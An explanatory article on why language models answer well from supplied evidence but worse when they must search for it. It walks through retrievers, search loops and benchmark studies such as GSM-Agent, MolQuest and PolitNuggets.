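# Reading Supplied Evidence and Searching for It: What Language Models Can Do When They Must Find the Relevant Passage First

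## Two tasks: answering from supplied text and finding the text first

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes more of it. People can give it a factual question along with the relevant text, or give it only the question and a search tool and leave it to find the text. Models that do the first task well often do the second much worse, sometimes on the same questions.

Suppose a parent asks, "My daughter has flu and will miss Friday's school camp. Do we get our money back?" (The school and its paperwork are invented.) The answer depends on two documents. In a March letter, the school named the outside company that runs the camp. In its charging policy, the school rules out reimbursement for company-run camps when a family gives less than fourteen days' notice.

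In the supplied-text setting, the parent pastes both documents under the question, and the model has to pick out two sentences and combine them to conclude that there is no refund. In the search setting, the model gets the same question and a search box for the school's website, which has nine hundred pages of newsletters, lunch menus and policies. Nothing in the question hints at an outside company or a charging policy, so the model has to suspect that such a document exists before it can look for one.

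Researchers have several names for these two tasks. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) call them "static" and "agentic" reasoning in *GSM-Agent*, a test built from school arithmetic problems. Zhu (2026) calls them reasoning "in" context and reasoning "through" context in *PolitNuggets*, a test in which models compile politicians' biographies.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, a set of 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of web pages to search, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) call any page that supports some part of the answer an evidence document, and a page that contains the answer itself a gold document. Of the two school documents, the camp letter is only evidence, while the charging policy is both evidence and gold. A gold document need not state the answer outright. If the question is how many papers someone has published, a personal page listing all seven papers counts as gold even if the number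 7 appears nowhere on it.

### Tokens, windows and retrievers

Models read text as tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens are roughly 75 English words, but the same passage can have different token counts in different models.

The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* includes the model's own response in the count. The limit matters much more in a search than for one question about a two-page letter, because each batch of results takes up room alongside the question and whatever the model found earlier.

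A retriever is a program that takes a query and returns the best-matching documents. There are two main kinds. BM25, the standard word-matching retriever, scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it, and gives rare words more weight than common ones. For the query "flu money back", it may well return a newsletter about flu vaccinations and a notice about money from the summer fair instead of the policy, which uses the word "reimbursement".

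An embedding model works on meaning instead. It turns the query and each document into a long list of numbers, a vector, and ranks documents by how closely their vectors match the query's. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, used a retriever of this kind, in which the probability of picking document z for question x grows with the product of the two vectors:

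p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

Here d(z) is the document's vector and q(x) is the question's. Training pushes texts about the same thing towards similar vectors, so "money back" and "reimbursement" can end up close together.

The choice of retriever can change a model's score a lot. When Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5 on their 830 questions, it answered 55.9% correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with an embedding model (Qwen3-Embedding-8B), and it made slightly fewer searches with the embedding model. But *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) lists exact wording and combinations of weak clues among the things that conventional retrievers of both kinds handle badly. Both kinds also return only a short list, and if a page isn't on it, the model can't recover that page by reasoning and would have to search again with a different query.

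### The search loop

In the search setting, a model can query again after reading the first results. Most search agents (models that search on their own) run some version of a loop called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The model reasons about what it needs, issues a query, reads the results, and repeats until it gives an answer.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, write the loop out formally. At step t the model has in front of it a history

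h_t = (q, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τ_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

where q is the question, each τ is a stretch of reasoning, each a is an action such as a search, and each o is what came back. From that history the model produces its next piece of reasoning and its next action. If the action is a search, the results join the history and the loop goes round again. If the action is an answer, the run ends. It can also end badly, when the model reaches a limit on steps, overflows its context window or hits a tool error. The full record of one attempt is its trajectory.

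A good trajectory for the camp question might take three searches. The model tries "camp refund illness" and gets last year's packing list. It reasons that schools tend to put such rules in a policy, tries "charging policy trips reimbursement", and opens the policy, where it learns that the rule depends on who runs the camp. So it searches for the March letter, finds the company's name and answers. The model had no reason to run the third search until it had read the policy.

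A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its calls and decides what text goes back into its context. Differences between harnesses affect results. In the harness that Liu and colleagues used, a search returns five results, each with at most 512 tokens of the document, and a separate tool fetches a full document. A run stops after 128 turns or 150 minutes. Zhu and colleagues also return five documents per search, but let the model page through the top 100. *Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a cruder harness in which each search adds the full contents of ten web pages to the context window. Runs in that harness often filled the window before using all their allowed searches.

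### What searching adds

The loop looks simple, and each turn of it asks for decisions that the supplied-text setting never does.

A model that has to search must notice what information is missing. When the policy and the letter are both supplied, a reader doesn't need to realise that the identity of the camp's organiser matters until they read the rule. A searching model has to recognise that it needs to look up the organiser, then write a query in words that the retriever can match to documents the model hasn't seen.

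It has to choose which result to open. This is a separate step from getting the right page into the results, and a model can fail at it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers planted a wrong hint in the prompt. In ten cases the model Qwen3.5 adopted the wrong answer. In eight of the ten, the gold page had turned up in its search results, but it opened that page in only three. (The preview of a page can carry the evidence too, so failing to open it isn't always fatal.)

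A model that searches for its evidence has to judge whether a lead has failed. Three fruitless searches for a refund form could mean that the form has another name, or that no form exists. The model also has to decide when to stop, because stopping too soon leaves it with incomplete evidence and searching too long fills its context window with irrelevant text. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) reports that the agents tested were limited mainly by failing to improve their queries as they searched and by stopping before they had enough evidence.

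In the supplied-text setting, whoever put the text together has already made all five of these decisions. A high score is therefore evidence of how well a model reads, but very little evidence of how well it would make those decisions itself.

### The arithmetic of finding and reading

One line of probability ties the two settings together. For any set of questions, and any fixed test of whether the model found the evidence,

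P(correct) = P(found) × P(correct if found) + P(not found) × P(correct if not found)

Suppose a model finds the evidence for 50% of questions, answers correctly 90% of the time when it has the evidence, and guesses correctly 2% of the time when it doesn't. Its score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.46. The table shows how the score changes when one skill improves and the others stay the same.

| Invented case | Found | Correct if found | Correct if not found | Overall |
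|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 90% | 2% | 46% |
| Better reading | 50% | 95% | 2% | 48.5% |
| Perfect reading | 50% | 100% | 2% | 51% |
| Better finding | 70% | 90% | 2% | 63.6% |

The rows compare unequal improvements, with a larger gain in finding than in reading. Even so, each extra point of finding raises overall accuracy more than an extra point of reading. A point of reading adds half a point overall, because it helps only on the half of the questions where the model has the evidence to read. A point of finding adds 0.88 points, the difference between 90% accuracy with the evidence and 2% without it. This ordering depends on the starting numbers, and if the model already found the evidence 95% of the time, an extra point of reading would help more.

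The same equation holds for real agents because it is an identity. *InterLV-Search* (2026) tests models on questions designed to require a search for particular images, and its second level has 225 questions. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the target image among its last search results for 80 of them and answered 59 of those correctly. It also answered 34 of the other 145 correctly, for a total of 93 out of 225, or 41.3%. More than a third of its correct answers came when the target was missing from those results.

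So the last term in the equation, though negligible in the made-up case, can be large. It covers lucky guesses, answers memorized in training, and answers the model pieces together from other pages. Researchers often check how much memory contributes by measuring closed-book accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right with no text and no search. Gemini-3.1-Pro's closed-book accuracy on those 225 questions was 28.5%. Lewis and colleagues' system got 11.8% right on one set of questions when none of the documents it had retrieved contained the answer. Liu and colleagues found a much lower figure on the 366 questions for which some of their six agents retrieved a gold document and others didn't. Agents without a gold document answered correctly 2.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for agents that had one.

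Liu and colleagues had good reason to compare agents on the same questions, because the equation describes a set of results and can't predict the effect of a change. Questions whose evidence is easy to find may also be easy to answer. If so, when a better searcher raises the share of questions with evidence found from 50% to 70%, the added questions will be harder, and the agent will answer fewer than 90% of them correctly. The 63.6% in the table would then be too high. Liu and colleagues also classify a wrong answer as a retrieval gap if the agent never found a gold document, and as a utilization gap if it found one and still answered wrong.

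Finding the evidence also gets harder when a question needs several pieces of it. If an answer requires four facts and the model has an independent 80% chance of finding each, it finds all four only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Its average recall, the share of the needed facts that it finds, is still 80%.

The 41% figure assumes that the model finds each fact independently, which is doubtful for searching. One good page may hold three of the four facts, which raises the chance of finding them all. In a chain like the camp question, where the policy sends the model to the letter, a model that misses an early link usually misses the later ones too. With each fact at 80%, the chance of finding all four could in principle be anything from 20% to 80%, depending on how the misses overlap, so the 41% only illustrates how fast small misses add up.

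### Why not supply everything?

If finding the relevant passage is the weak point, it is sometimes possible to skip the search and put the whole collection in the context window. At 300 words a page, the invented school's website comes to about 360,000 tokens, and OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's maximum input as 922,000 tokens.

Larger collections don't fit in a model's context window. Chen and colleagues built theirs to be small enough for research budgets, but it still has 100,195 documents averaging 5,179 words, or roughly 690 million tokens. That is about 750 times GPT-6 Astra's input limit. Even without the limit, reading the collection once would cost about $5,500 at the $8 per million input tokens listed on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The open web is many orders of magnitude larger and changes daily. Accuracy also tends to fall as the context window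 fills.

Developers dealt with this in roughly three overlapping stages. In 2020 Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation. Their system split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, searched them once for each question, and passed the few best matches to a model that wrote the answer. The model could not choose what to fetch next. In the second stage, context windows grew until people could supply whole reports. But *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) points out that someone or something still had to assemble the text before the reasoning began, and so had to guess what the reasoning would need. The third stage, in which models search for themselves, has roots in earlier work such as *WebGPT* (2021), on answering questions with a browser. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other early methods, Self-Ask and IRCoT, that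 prompt a model to break a question into parts and look up evidence for each. In February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a product that runs long web searches on its own.

### How researchers compare the two settings

Measuring the gap between the settings takes some care, because a search test and a reading test usually differ in their questions as well. Experimenters have come up with several designs:

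- In a paired-problem test, such as Zhu and colleagues' *GSM-Agent*, the model gets the same problem twice, once with all the facts in the prompt and once with only the question and a search tool.
- In a replay test, such as the one in Zhu's *PolitNuggets*, the researcher saves the pages that one agent collected and asks other models to do the task from those pages alone.
- In a supplied-results test, the experimenter takes questions written for the open web and puts a batch of search results straight into the prompt.
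- In an oracle condition, the experimenter hands the model the right documents, to see how well it does when finding them is no longer its job.
- In a trajectory analysis, researchers compare every document that an agent retrieved with a list of the relevant ones, and work out from the record whether each wrong answer was a failure to find or a failure to use.
- In a closed-book test, the model gets neither text nor tools, which shows how many of the answers it knew already.

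## The same problem given both ways

In a paired-problem test, the problems are equally hard in both conditions, so if a model does worse when it has to search, the cause must be how it gets its facts. It is harder to tell which part of that process lowers its score, because supplying the text tends to change several things at once.

### School arithmetic with the facts hidden

Zhu and colleagues made their test from GSM8K, a public set of school word problems. In one of these, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each problem into a question and its premises, the separate facts needed to answer it, and then wrote a realistic document around each premise. April's sales might become a chat between Natalia and her father, and May's a diary entry. A problem has 4.4 documents on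 average and 14 at most.

All the documents go into one database, where unrelated problems about someone called Alice could get mixed up. To prevent that, the researchers gave different dates to problems that share a name, and gave names to unnamed characters such as "a farmer". They also removed the names from the text of 30% of the documents, so that searching for "Natalia" wouldn't be enough to find everything. Finally, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each problem with its documents and discarded the problems it got wrong, which left 7,323 problems and 32,315 documents.

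A model under test is given only the question. It can make up to 50 tool calls before it has to answer, and each call either runs a new search or gets the next five results.

### Thirty-six searches for some apples

One of the problems is "How much more did Kelly pay than Becky in May 1990?" The answer depends on six documents: for each shopper, a price label, a record of the apples she bought and a note of her discount. With all six in the prompt, the problem takes a few lines of multiplication and subtraction, but the question doesn't mention apples, a shop or a discount.

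OpenAI's o3 started with variations on the question's own words, such as "payment" and "ledger". Its fifth search turned up Becky's discount record. For the next two dozen searches it mostly guessed at what the money might have been for, and tried an electricity bill, lunches, membership dues, a field trip and a phone bill. Only at the thirtieth search did it look for a discount for Kelly. The thirty-first, "Kelly coupon May 1990", brought up her discount note and her apple order, and after that things went quickly. Search 34 found both price labels and search 35 found Becky's purchase log. (The model searched once more anyway.)

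The clue that solved the problem, that discounts were involved, first appeared in o3's fifth search, but o3 did not follow it up until later. The clue's importance is easier to see in hindsight, and someone reading the six documents side by side would not have to decide when to pursue it.

### What the models scored

Zhu and colleagues ran most models three times on a sample of 100 problems. The table shows seven of the twelve models in their main comparison.

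| Model | Correct | Found every document | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 53% | 13.3 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 52% | 10.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56% | 42% | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 25% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 37% | 24% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 8% | 0.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13% | 9% | 2.1 |

With 100 problems, a difference of a few points between two models means little, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too wide to be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3 averaged less than one search per problem, although the problems typically need four documents.

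The best evidence that finding the documents is the bottleneck comes from a side experiment with smaller databases. The problems were of the same kind, with just as many documents each, but there were fewer documents about other people to wade through. With a database a sixteenth of the size, o3 rose from 68% to 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 38% to 62%, even though Gemini made no more searches than before. The arithmetic had not become any easier. (Llama 4 Maverick hardly moved, so the effect isn't universal.)

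The retriever also affects the results here. With the weakest of the three embedding models Zhu and colleagues tried, o3 dropped from 68% to 56% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 38% to 23%. They call the effect of changing the embedding model marginal, which was true for several other models.

### Searching more, and going back

To test whether the weaker models stop searching too early, the researchers prompted three of them to continue whenever they tried to stop. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went from 5 tool calls per problem to 25. It found every document for 44% of the problems, up from 24%, but its accuracy rose only from 37% to 40%. Llama 4 Maverick found every document for 32% of the problems, up from 17%, but its accuracy fell from 20% to 13%. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 13% to 26%, with ten times as many searches.

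Maverick found all the facts it needed for 32% of the problems but answered 13% correctly, so on at least 19% it had them and still answered wrongly. These are utilization gaps, and they occur even in school arithmetic. Irrelevant text may be one reason, since each extra search adds up to five more documents about unrelated people's purchases to the context.

Zhu and colleagues then studied the order of the models' searches. They sorted the documents into 250 clusters by meaning, so that grocery receipts, for example, were grouped together, and assigned each query to the nearest cluster. Each query could go to a new cluster, stay in the same one, or return to one that the model had left. In the Kelly problem, o3 searched a cluster of financial records on its third query and found nothing. Two searches later, it returned to that cluster with different wording and found Becky's discount.

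Models that returned to earlier topics more often scored higher. Returns made up 25% of o3's steps, 17% of GPT-5's, 7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and none of DeepSeek-V3's. The researchers take this as a sign that going back with a better query is a core search skill, and it may well be. But a model that searches once or twice has little or no chance to return, so the correlation partly reflects that better models searched more. When the researchers pushed Kimi K2 to keep going, its return rate rose to 32%, higher than o3's, but its accuracy stayed at 40%.

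They also tested the idea by adding a "revisit" tool that worked exactly like the search tool but came with instructions to use it for going back to earlier topics. Qwen3-235B, from Alibaba, rose from 19% to 46%. Kimi K2 rose from 37% to 46%, but it reached the same 46% when the prompt merely told it to think more. Llama 4 Maverick fell from 20% to 11%, and in three-quarters of its runs it did not follow the required answer format. Prompting a model to search more thoughtfully can therefore help a good deal, but it is less clear whether the gains come from going back to earlier topics.

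### Two problems with the comparison

In *GSM-Agent*, every model in the table has an accuracy higher than its rate of complete searches. o3 answered 68% of the problems correctly but found all the documents for only 53%. Even if it answered every one of those correctly, the other 15 points must come from the 47% of problems where it was missing something, so it got at least about a third of those right. This raises the question of how it solved problems with a number missing.

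A model can sometimes solve a problem without the missing document. Claude was instructed to turn implicit knowledge into explicit premises when splitting up the problems, so a document may state something that any reader would assume. A model can also guess the missing fact or remember the answer. The original problems are public, and the rewritten ones keep the same numbers and usually the same names, so a model that had memorized the Natalia problem could answer 72 without searching.

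DeepSeek-R1 expected a different format for tool calls, made essentially no searches, and got 0.3% of the problems right. This accident is the closest the results come to a closed-book test. It suggests that R1, at least, could solve few of the problems from memory, though a model with broken tools is hardly a fair test.

The bigger weakness is that the comparison assumes every model would solve every problem with the documents supplied. The reported drops, about 33 points for GPT-5 and 80 for DeepSeek-V3, are each model's score subtracted from 100%. The only basis for this assumption is the filter, which kept the problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved. The filter puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet's supplied-text score near the top, but that model isn't in the main comparison. Other models would presumably do well on school arithmetic too, but some of them would miss some problems.

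With the smallest database, GPT-4o found every document for 47% of the problems but answered only 35% correctly. Even if all its correct answers came from complete searches, it answered wrongly after about a quarter of its complete searches.

Search scores also have a ceiling, since only 88% of the problems were solved by any model. Some of the remaining 12% may be faulty or impossible to search for. Neither correction comes close to explaining an 80-point drop, but they matter for GPT-5, where up to 12 of the 33 missing points could come from problems that no model solved.

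### Laboratory tests, all at once or one at a time

Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) did measure both versions in *MolQuest*, and got a very different result. The task is to work out the structure of an unknown molecule from laboratory data, using 530 molecules collected from recent journal articles. In the supplied-text version, the model gets all the data at once, including the molecular formula and the NMR spectra, which give information about the surroundings of the hydrogen and carbon atoms. In the interactive version, the model requests data through 14 tools, one for each kind of measurement or check, and decides when it has enough data to answer. An answer counts as correct only if the structure matches exactly.

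| Model | All data supplied | Data ordered step by step | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | 4.7% | 15.3% | +10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.7% | 11.3% | +5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4% | 11.7% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.1% | 51.5% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.5% | 25.7% | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 20.4% | 16.6% | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1% | 48.3% | −3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 22.1% | −8.1 |
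| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20.6% | 11.3% | −9.3 |

The scores of the three models left out of the table changed by less than two points. The average across all twelve models is almost the same, 21.2% with everything supplied and 20.9% step by step.

One reason there is no general drop is that *MolQuest* removes most of what made the Kelly problem hard. The menu lists every available test by name, so a model doesn't have to suspect that a carbon spectrum exists or think up words to find it. There are also no spectra of other molecules to confuse it. The model still has to choose which tests to order, fit the results together as they arrive, and know when to stop.

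Han and colleagues think the step-by-step format helps some models by breaking a big task into small ones, and exposes poor planning in others. The gains look consistent with this. In the supplied-text version, only 14% of Qwen3 Max's answers had the right molecular formula, even though the formula was in the prompt. In the step-by-step format, 48% did.

But the two prompts differ in more than how they deliver the data. The interactive prompt suggests a way of working, tells the model to pause and reason after every result, and includes a tool that calculates how many rings and double bonds the formula implies. The supplied-text prompt asks for the answer directly. A model that doesn't reason at length by default could gain from that extra help alone. DeepSeek V3.2 fits this explanation, because it gained 5.7 points in its ordinary version and lost 3.8 in its "thinking" version, which already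 reasons at length before answering.

The losses have a similar problem. The interactive prompt tells the model that each test costs time and money and that it should order as few as possible, so a model that follows the prompt ends up with less evidence than it gets in the supplied-text version. Han and colleagues attribute the weak scores of Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5.2 to early stopping, as each averaged under four rounds. Early stopping can't fully explain those scores, because GPT-5.2 stopped earliest of all and still did better than it did with everything supplied.

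Models' ranking when they are given the evidence is a poor guide to their ranking when they must find it. Kimi K2 Thinking beat Qwen3 Max by 16 points when given all the data, but lost by 4 when the models had to request it. Rankings also change in medical diagnosis. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) compares models that receive the full case with models that must draw out the findings in a consultation, where success is about 20% lower on average. GPT-5-mini did better than DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6 with the full case, but worse than both in the consultation.

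### A report one file away

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent almost nothing to search for. Its agents answer multiple-choice questions about water chemistry by running PHREEQC, a simulator that always produces the same output for the same input and writes a long report on each run. In the inline condition, the harness pastes the report into the model's context, cutting the middle out of very long ones. In the other main condition, the agent gets only a table of contents and opens the sections it wants, so it already knows that the report exists and where it is.

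Because the simulator is so predictable, the researchers could re-run all 11,007 simulations that the agents had launched and check each attempt, without a human or a model as judge. They asked whether the agent's simulation computed the right value, whether the agent saw that value, and whether it then answered with it. They call these build, exposure and closure. This splits "found" from the previous section's equation into two steps:

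P(correct) = P(computed) × P(seen if computed) × P(used if seen) + correct answers given without seeing the value

GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points lower with the table of contents than with the pasted report. GPT-5.2 scored 7.9 points lower, but that drop wasn't statistically significant after correction for testing five models. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no detectable loss.

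The loss came from agents using a second file instead of the report. They can ask the simulator to write selected numbers to this file, which gives more digits than the report does. With the table of contents, the three GPT models did not open the report in 42% to 60% of their attempts, and usually answered from the second file. In one question, the report gives a pH of 2.751, which is the right option. GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 in the second file, truncated it instead of rounding, and picked 2.750.

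So which part of the process failed? The table follows GPT-5.2, with the three rates taken from the questions that have numeric answers.

| How GPT-5.2 got the report | Computed | Seen, if computed | Used, if seen | Report never opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted in | 65% | 97% | 95% | 0% |
| Table of contents | 63% | 91% | 82% | 60% |
| Table of contents, told how to round | 66% | 89% | 82% | 55% |
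| Table of contents, told which file to trust | 63% | 95% | 99% | 0% |

The agent computed the right value about as often in every condition, but how often it saw the value and, above all, how often it used it varied. Telling it to round properly had no effect, while telling it that the report was the authoritative file fully restored its accuracy to its level in the pasted-in condition.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the most closely controlled comparison of the three studies. Their ordinary conditions had different system prompts, and the one for pasted reports discouraged the agent from reading further files. So they took GPT-5.2's attempts on 131 questions, froze each one just after its first successful simulation, and continued it separately with the report pasted in and with the table of contents, using the same system prompt for both. The model had access to the text either way, so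 only how it received the text differed. Over three repeats, it got 280 of 393 right with the report pasted in and 243 of 393 with the table of contents, a difference of 9.4 percentage points. On the 84 questions where the frozen report definitely contained the right value, the scores were 93.7% and 83.7%.

How much this matters elsewhere depends on the task. The wrong options usually differ from the right one only in the last digit, so a rounding error makes the answer wrong. When the researchers removed the options and accepted answers within a small tolerance, GPT-5.4 still skipped the report two-thirds of the time, but it did only slightly worse on those questions than on the others (57% against 65%). Looking things up also has advantages. GPT-5.4 computed the right value more often with the table of contents than with pasted reports, and when it was clear which file to trust, it scored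 81.6%, about eight points higher than in either plain condition.

### What a supplied passage gives away

A paired test keeps the question the same, but other things can change along with the text. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *From Evidence to Action*, which tests agents that must check the relevant facts before carrying out tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. In the first version of one comparison, the model received the complete evidence and judged whether to allow a proposed action. In the second, it did the whole job itself. On the same 100 cases, models got 95% to 99% right in the first version and 28% to 52% in the second. The gaps were 43, 66 and 69 points for the three combinations of model and harness.

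But judging a proposed refund is much easier than working out which refund to make, whoever gathers the evidence. So the researchers ran a control in which both versions supplied the proposed action and the model only had to allow it, block it or defer. The gap shrank to 11 and 13 points for two of the three combinations. The third, GLM-5.2 in a harness called Inspect, did 10 points better when it investigated for itself. Formatting errors may explain that reversal, because 23 of its 99 answers broke the required format when the evidence was supplied, compared with one when it investigated. The control also used different scoring and a different mix of cases, so the two sets of gaps can't simply be subtracted. But a good part of the original gap of 43 to 69 points clearly came from something other than finding facts.

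Lin and colleagues also say that the evidence they supplied was preselected. Preselection is the hardest thing to remove from any paired test, because a supplied passage gives the model the facts and also shows which ones matter. Anyone given the six documents about Kelly and Becky learns that the question is about apples, that there were discounts, and that nothing else matters, so they don't need to wonder whether Kelly also bought bread.

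This effect is stronger in *GSM-Agent* than it had to be, because the instructions for writing the questions called for some vagueness. "How many clips did Natalia sell altogether?" was acceptable, but adding "in April and May" gave away too much. In the supplied-text setting, the documents fill in the missing months, while in the search setting the model has to guess the scope of the question as well as find the facts. Zhu and colleagues left one Claude model out of the main comparison because it often asked the user for more information, which seems a sensible reaction.

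The questions in *InteractComp* (2025) deliberately leave out the details needed to single out the right answer, so the model has to get those details from the user. Models answered 41% to 72% of the questions correctly when given the complete context, but 7% to 10% when given only a search tool. This gap is almost no evidence of how well the models search, because searching cannot reveal what the user meant.

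The simulator study found the same effect on a smaller scale. Pasting the report into the context shows the model which file the answer should come from. A single instruction naming that file was enough to recover the points GPT-5.2 had lost.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether newer models can work out for themselves which facts matter. Its 43 tasks ask for a plan, such as a delivery schedule or a nursing rota. Some of the facts are known only to a simulated colleague, who answers specific questions and ignores vague ones like "any other constraints?" The model is asking rather than searching, but it still has to realise what it doesn't know.

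They scored each plan from 0 (the best possible plan) to 1 (a plan that can't work). GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.03 when given every fact. When it had to ask for them, its first plans averaged 0.60, and 58% were unworkable.

Many of the facts that change the best plan are paired with a decoy, a similar fact that doesn't change it. In a task with two vehicles, for instance, it matters that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, but a similar deadline for vehicle 2 makes no difference. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the decoys, so they showed only a slight preference for the facts that mattered. On the 17 larger tasks with a proven best plan, that preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task on these and learned 37% of the facts that mattered.

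It can be hard to tell a real constraint from its decoy before you have partly solved the problem, so a perfect score is too much to expect. Still, one well-chosen question would have been enough to get the facts in these tasks. In a replay test, such as Zhu's in *PolitNuggets*, the supplied pages come from another agent's search rather than from someone who knows the answer.

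## Pages found by one agent and handed to other models

Zhu built a replay test around political biographies. An agent has to reconstruct a politician's education, party roles, jobs and family from the web. The sample has 200 US legislators and 200 cabinet members of other governents, the latter from WhoGov, a dataset of more than 58,000 ministers. The test covers over 10,000 facts about these politicians, many of them in local newspapers and foreign-language government pages.

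The agents work under two conditions. With Wikipedia, an agent starts with the politician's Wikipedia page and has to check it and fill its gaps. Without Wikipedia, the agent starts with little more than a name and can't open wiki pages.

### Supervisor, searcher and archive

Zhu put every model in the same harness, which divides the work among a supervisor, a searcher and a coder. The supervisor keeps a running summary and a to-do list of gaps, and hands out one assignment at a time. The searcher runs queries, opens promising pages and saves useful passages, with their sources, in an archive. It then reports back, and the supervisor updates the list. The supervisor drops a gap after three failed attempts, and a run can make at most 100 model calls. Finally, the coder turns the supervisor's report and the archived passages into a structured record.

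The archive is meant to keep details that summaries lose. When Zhu disabled it, leaving the supervisor with only the searcher's summaries, the score for finding career events fell by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The run on Erik Solheim, a former Norwegian environment minister, shows how the roles work together. A first round of searches in Norwegian and English found the outline of his career, including his years as party leader and his time at the UN Environment Programme, but not the names of his wives, his early schooling, or what he did between 1985 and 1987. A narrower search showed that he had worked for an association for disabled people during those years. The supervisor's next assignment, on his schooling, mentioned Bislett, the part of Oslo where he grew up. Adding that name to the query turned up a newspaper fact box that listed both schools.

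The finished answer key has 36 entries for Solheim. The agent matched 23 fully and five partly, and missed eight. Five of the missed entries were posts he took up after 2018, and the others included a year as an air force conscript. Nearly everything the agent did write down was right. (One of its 33 entries gives his sibling as "NA", and the grader marked it as fully supported.)

### Scoring against a growing answer key

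There are two levels of scoring. At the event level, an entry for a job counts as correct if the role, the organisation and the start and end years are right. At the attribute level, the exact official title and the months must be right too, with a month's leeway. Zhu reports both as F1, which combines precision P, the share of an agent's entries that are correct, with recall R, measured here against the key:

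F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so an agent can't score well by listing only three safe facts or by listing everything it can think of.

No complete list exists of what the politician Erik Solheim has done, so Zhu expanded the answer key as runs found new facts. The first batch of runs supplied the initial facts. When a later run proposed a new one, another model, GPT-5-mini, checked it against the passages in that run's archive, and the fact was added if they supported it. Zhu then scored every system against the final key. The main target excludes facts already on Solheim's Wikipedia page.

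This is a sensible way to avoid penalizing an agent for finding a true fact, but it changes what recall measures. If a minister once ran a brewery and no agent found out, no agent loses a point for missing it, so true recall is probably lower than the published figures. Precision may also be overstated, since the prompt instructs GPT-5-mini to choose "likely_true" when the evidence is thin. An independent search service checked 2,243 of the accepted facts and found 82 false, or 3.7%. This suggests that most facts in the key are correct, but it doesn't measure how many are missing.

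The event scores are safer to rely on than the attribute scores. When xAI's Grok 4 Fast wrote US biographies from memory, it scored 0.216 on events and 0.248 on attributes. An attribute match requires an event match, so the attribute score can't be higher than the event score if both cover the same politicians. Perhaps the averages leave some politicians out.

### Agents omit more than they invent

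Besides Grok, Zhu tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3, all fairly cheap models from 2025. All four agents had much higher precision than recall on events. On US politicians, with Wikipedia, Grok had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.70, while the larger Qwen model had 0.82 and 0.38. Precision is lower at the attribute level, at 0.60 for Grok, so the agents often get the month or the exact title wrong even for jobs they have correctly identified.

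Zhu takes the low recall as a sign that models handle a passage well once they have it but fail to find it. That may be right, but low recall alone isn't enough to show it, because an agent that saves the right passage and then leaves the fact out of the biography also loses recall.

It is also hard to say how much recall to expect. In a companion study with a similar system, *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three researchers to compile one of the biographies by hand. The subject was Jean-Paul Senninger, a Luxembourg diplomat with no Wikipedia biography. The researchers' average recall was 0.72. The best of them recovered 19 of 24 facts in a little over seven hours, and Grok recovered the same number in 25 minutes. This is only one diplomat, but the result suggests that a recall of 0.7 is respectable for this kind of work.

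When Zhu, Yang and colleagues rebuilt their system around GPT-5.5, a newer model, recall was 12.6 points higher than with Grok and precision was 7.9 points lower, at roughly forty times the cost. Some of the drop in precision may come from the answer key, which they had compiled from ten earlier biographies for each politician, so a true fact that only GPT-5.5 found would count as an error.

### Taking Wikipedia away

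Grok's event score barely changed when it started without the Wikipedia page, falling from 0.768 to 0.766 on US politicians and from 0.712 to 0.708 on the others. At first sight, this suggests that supplying text to a good searcher does not help.

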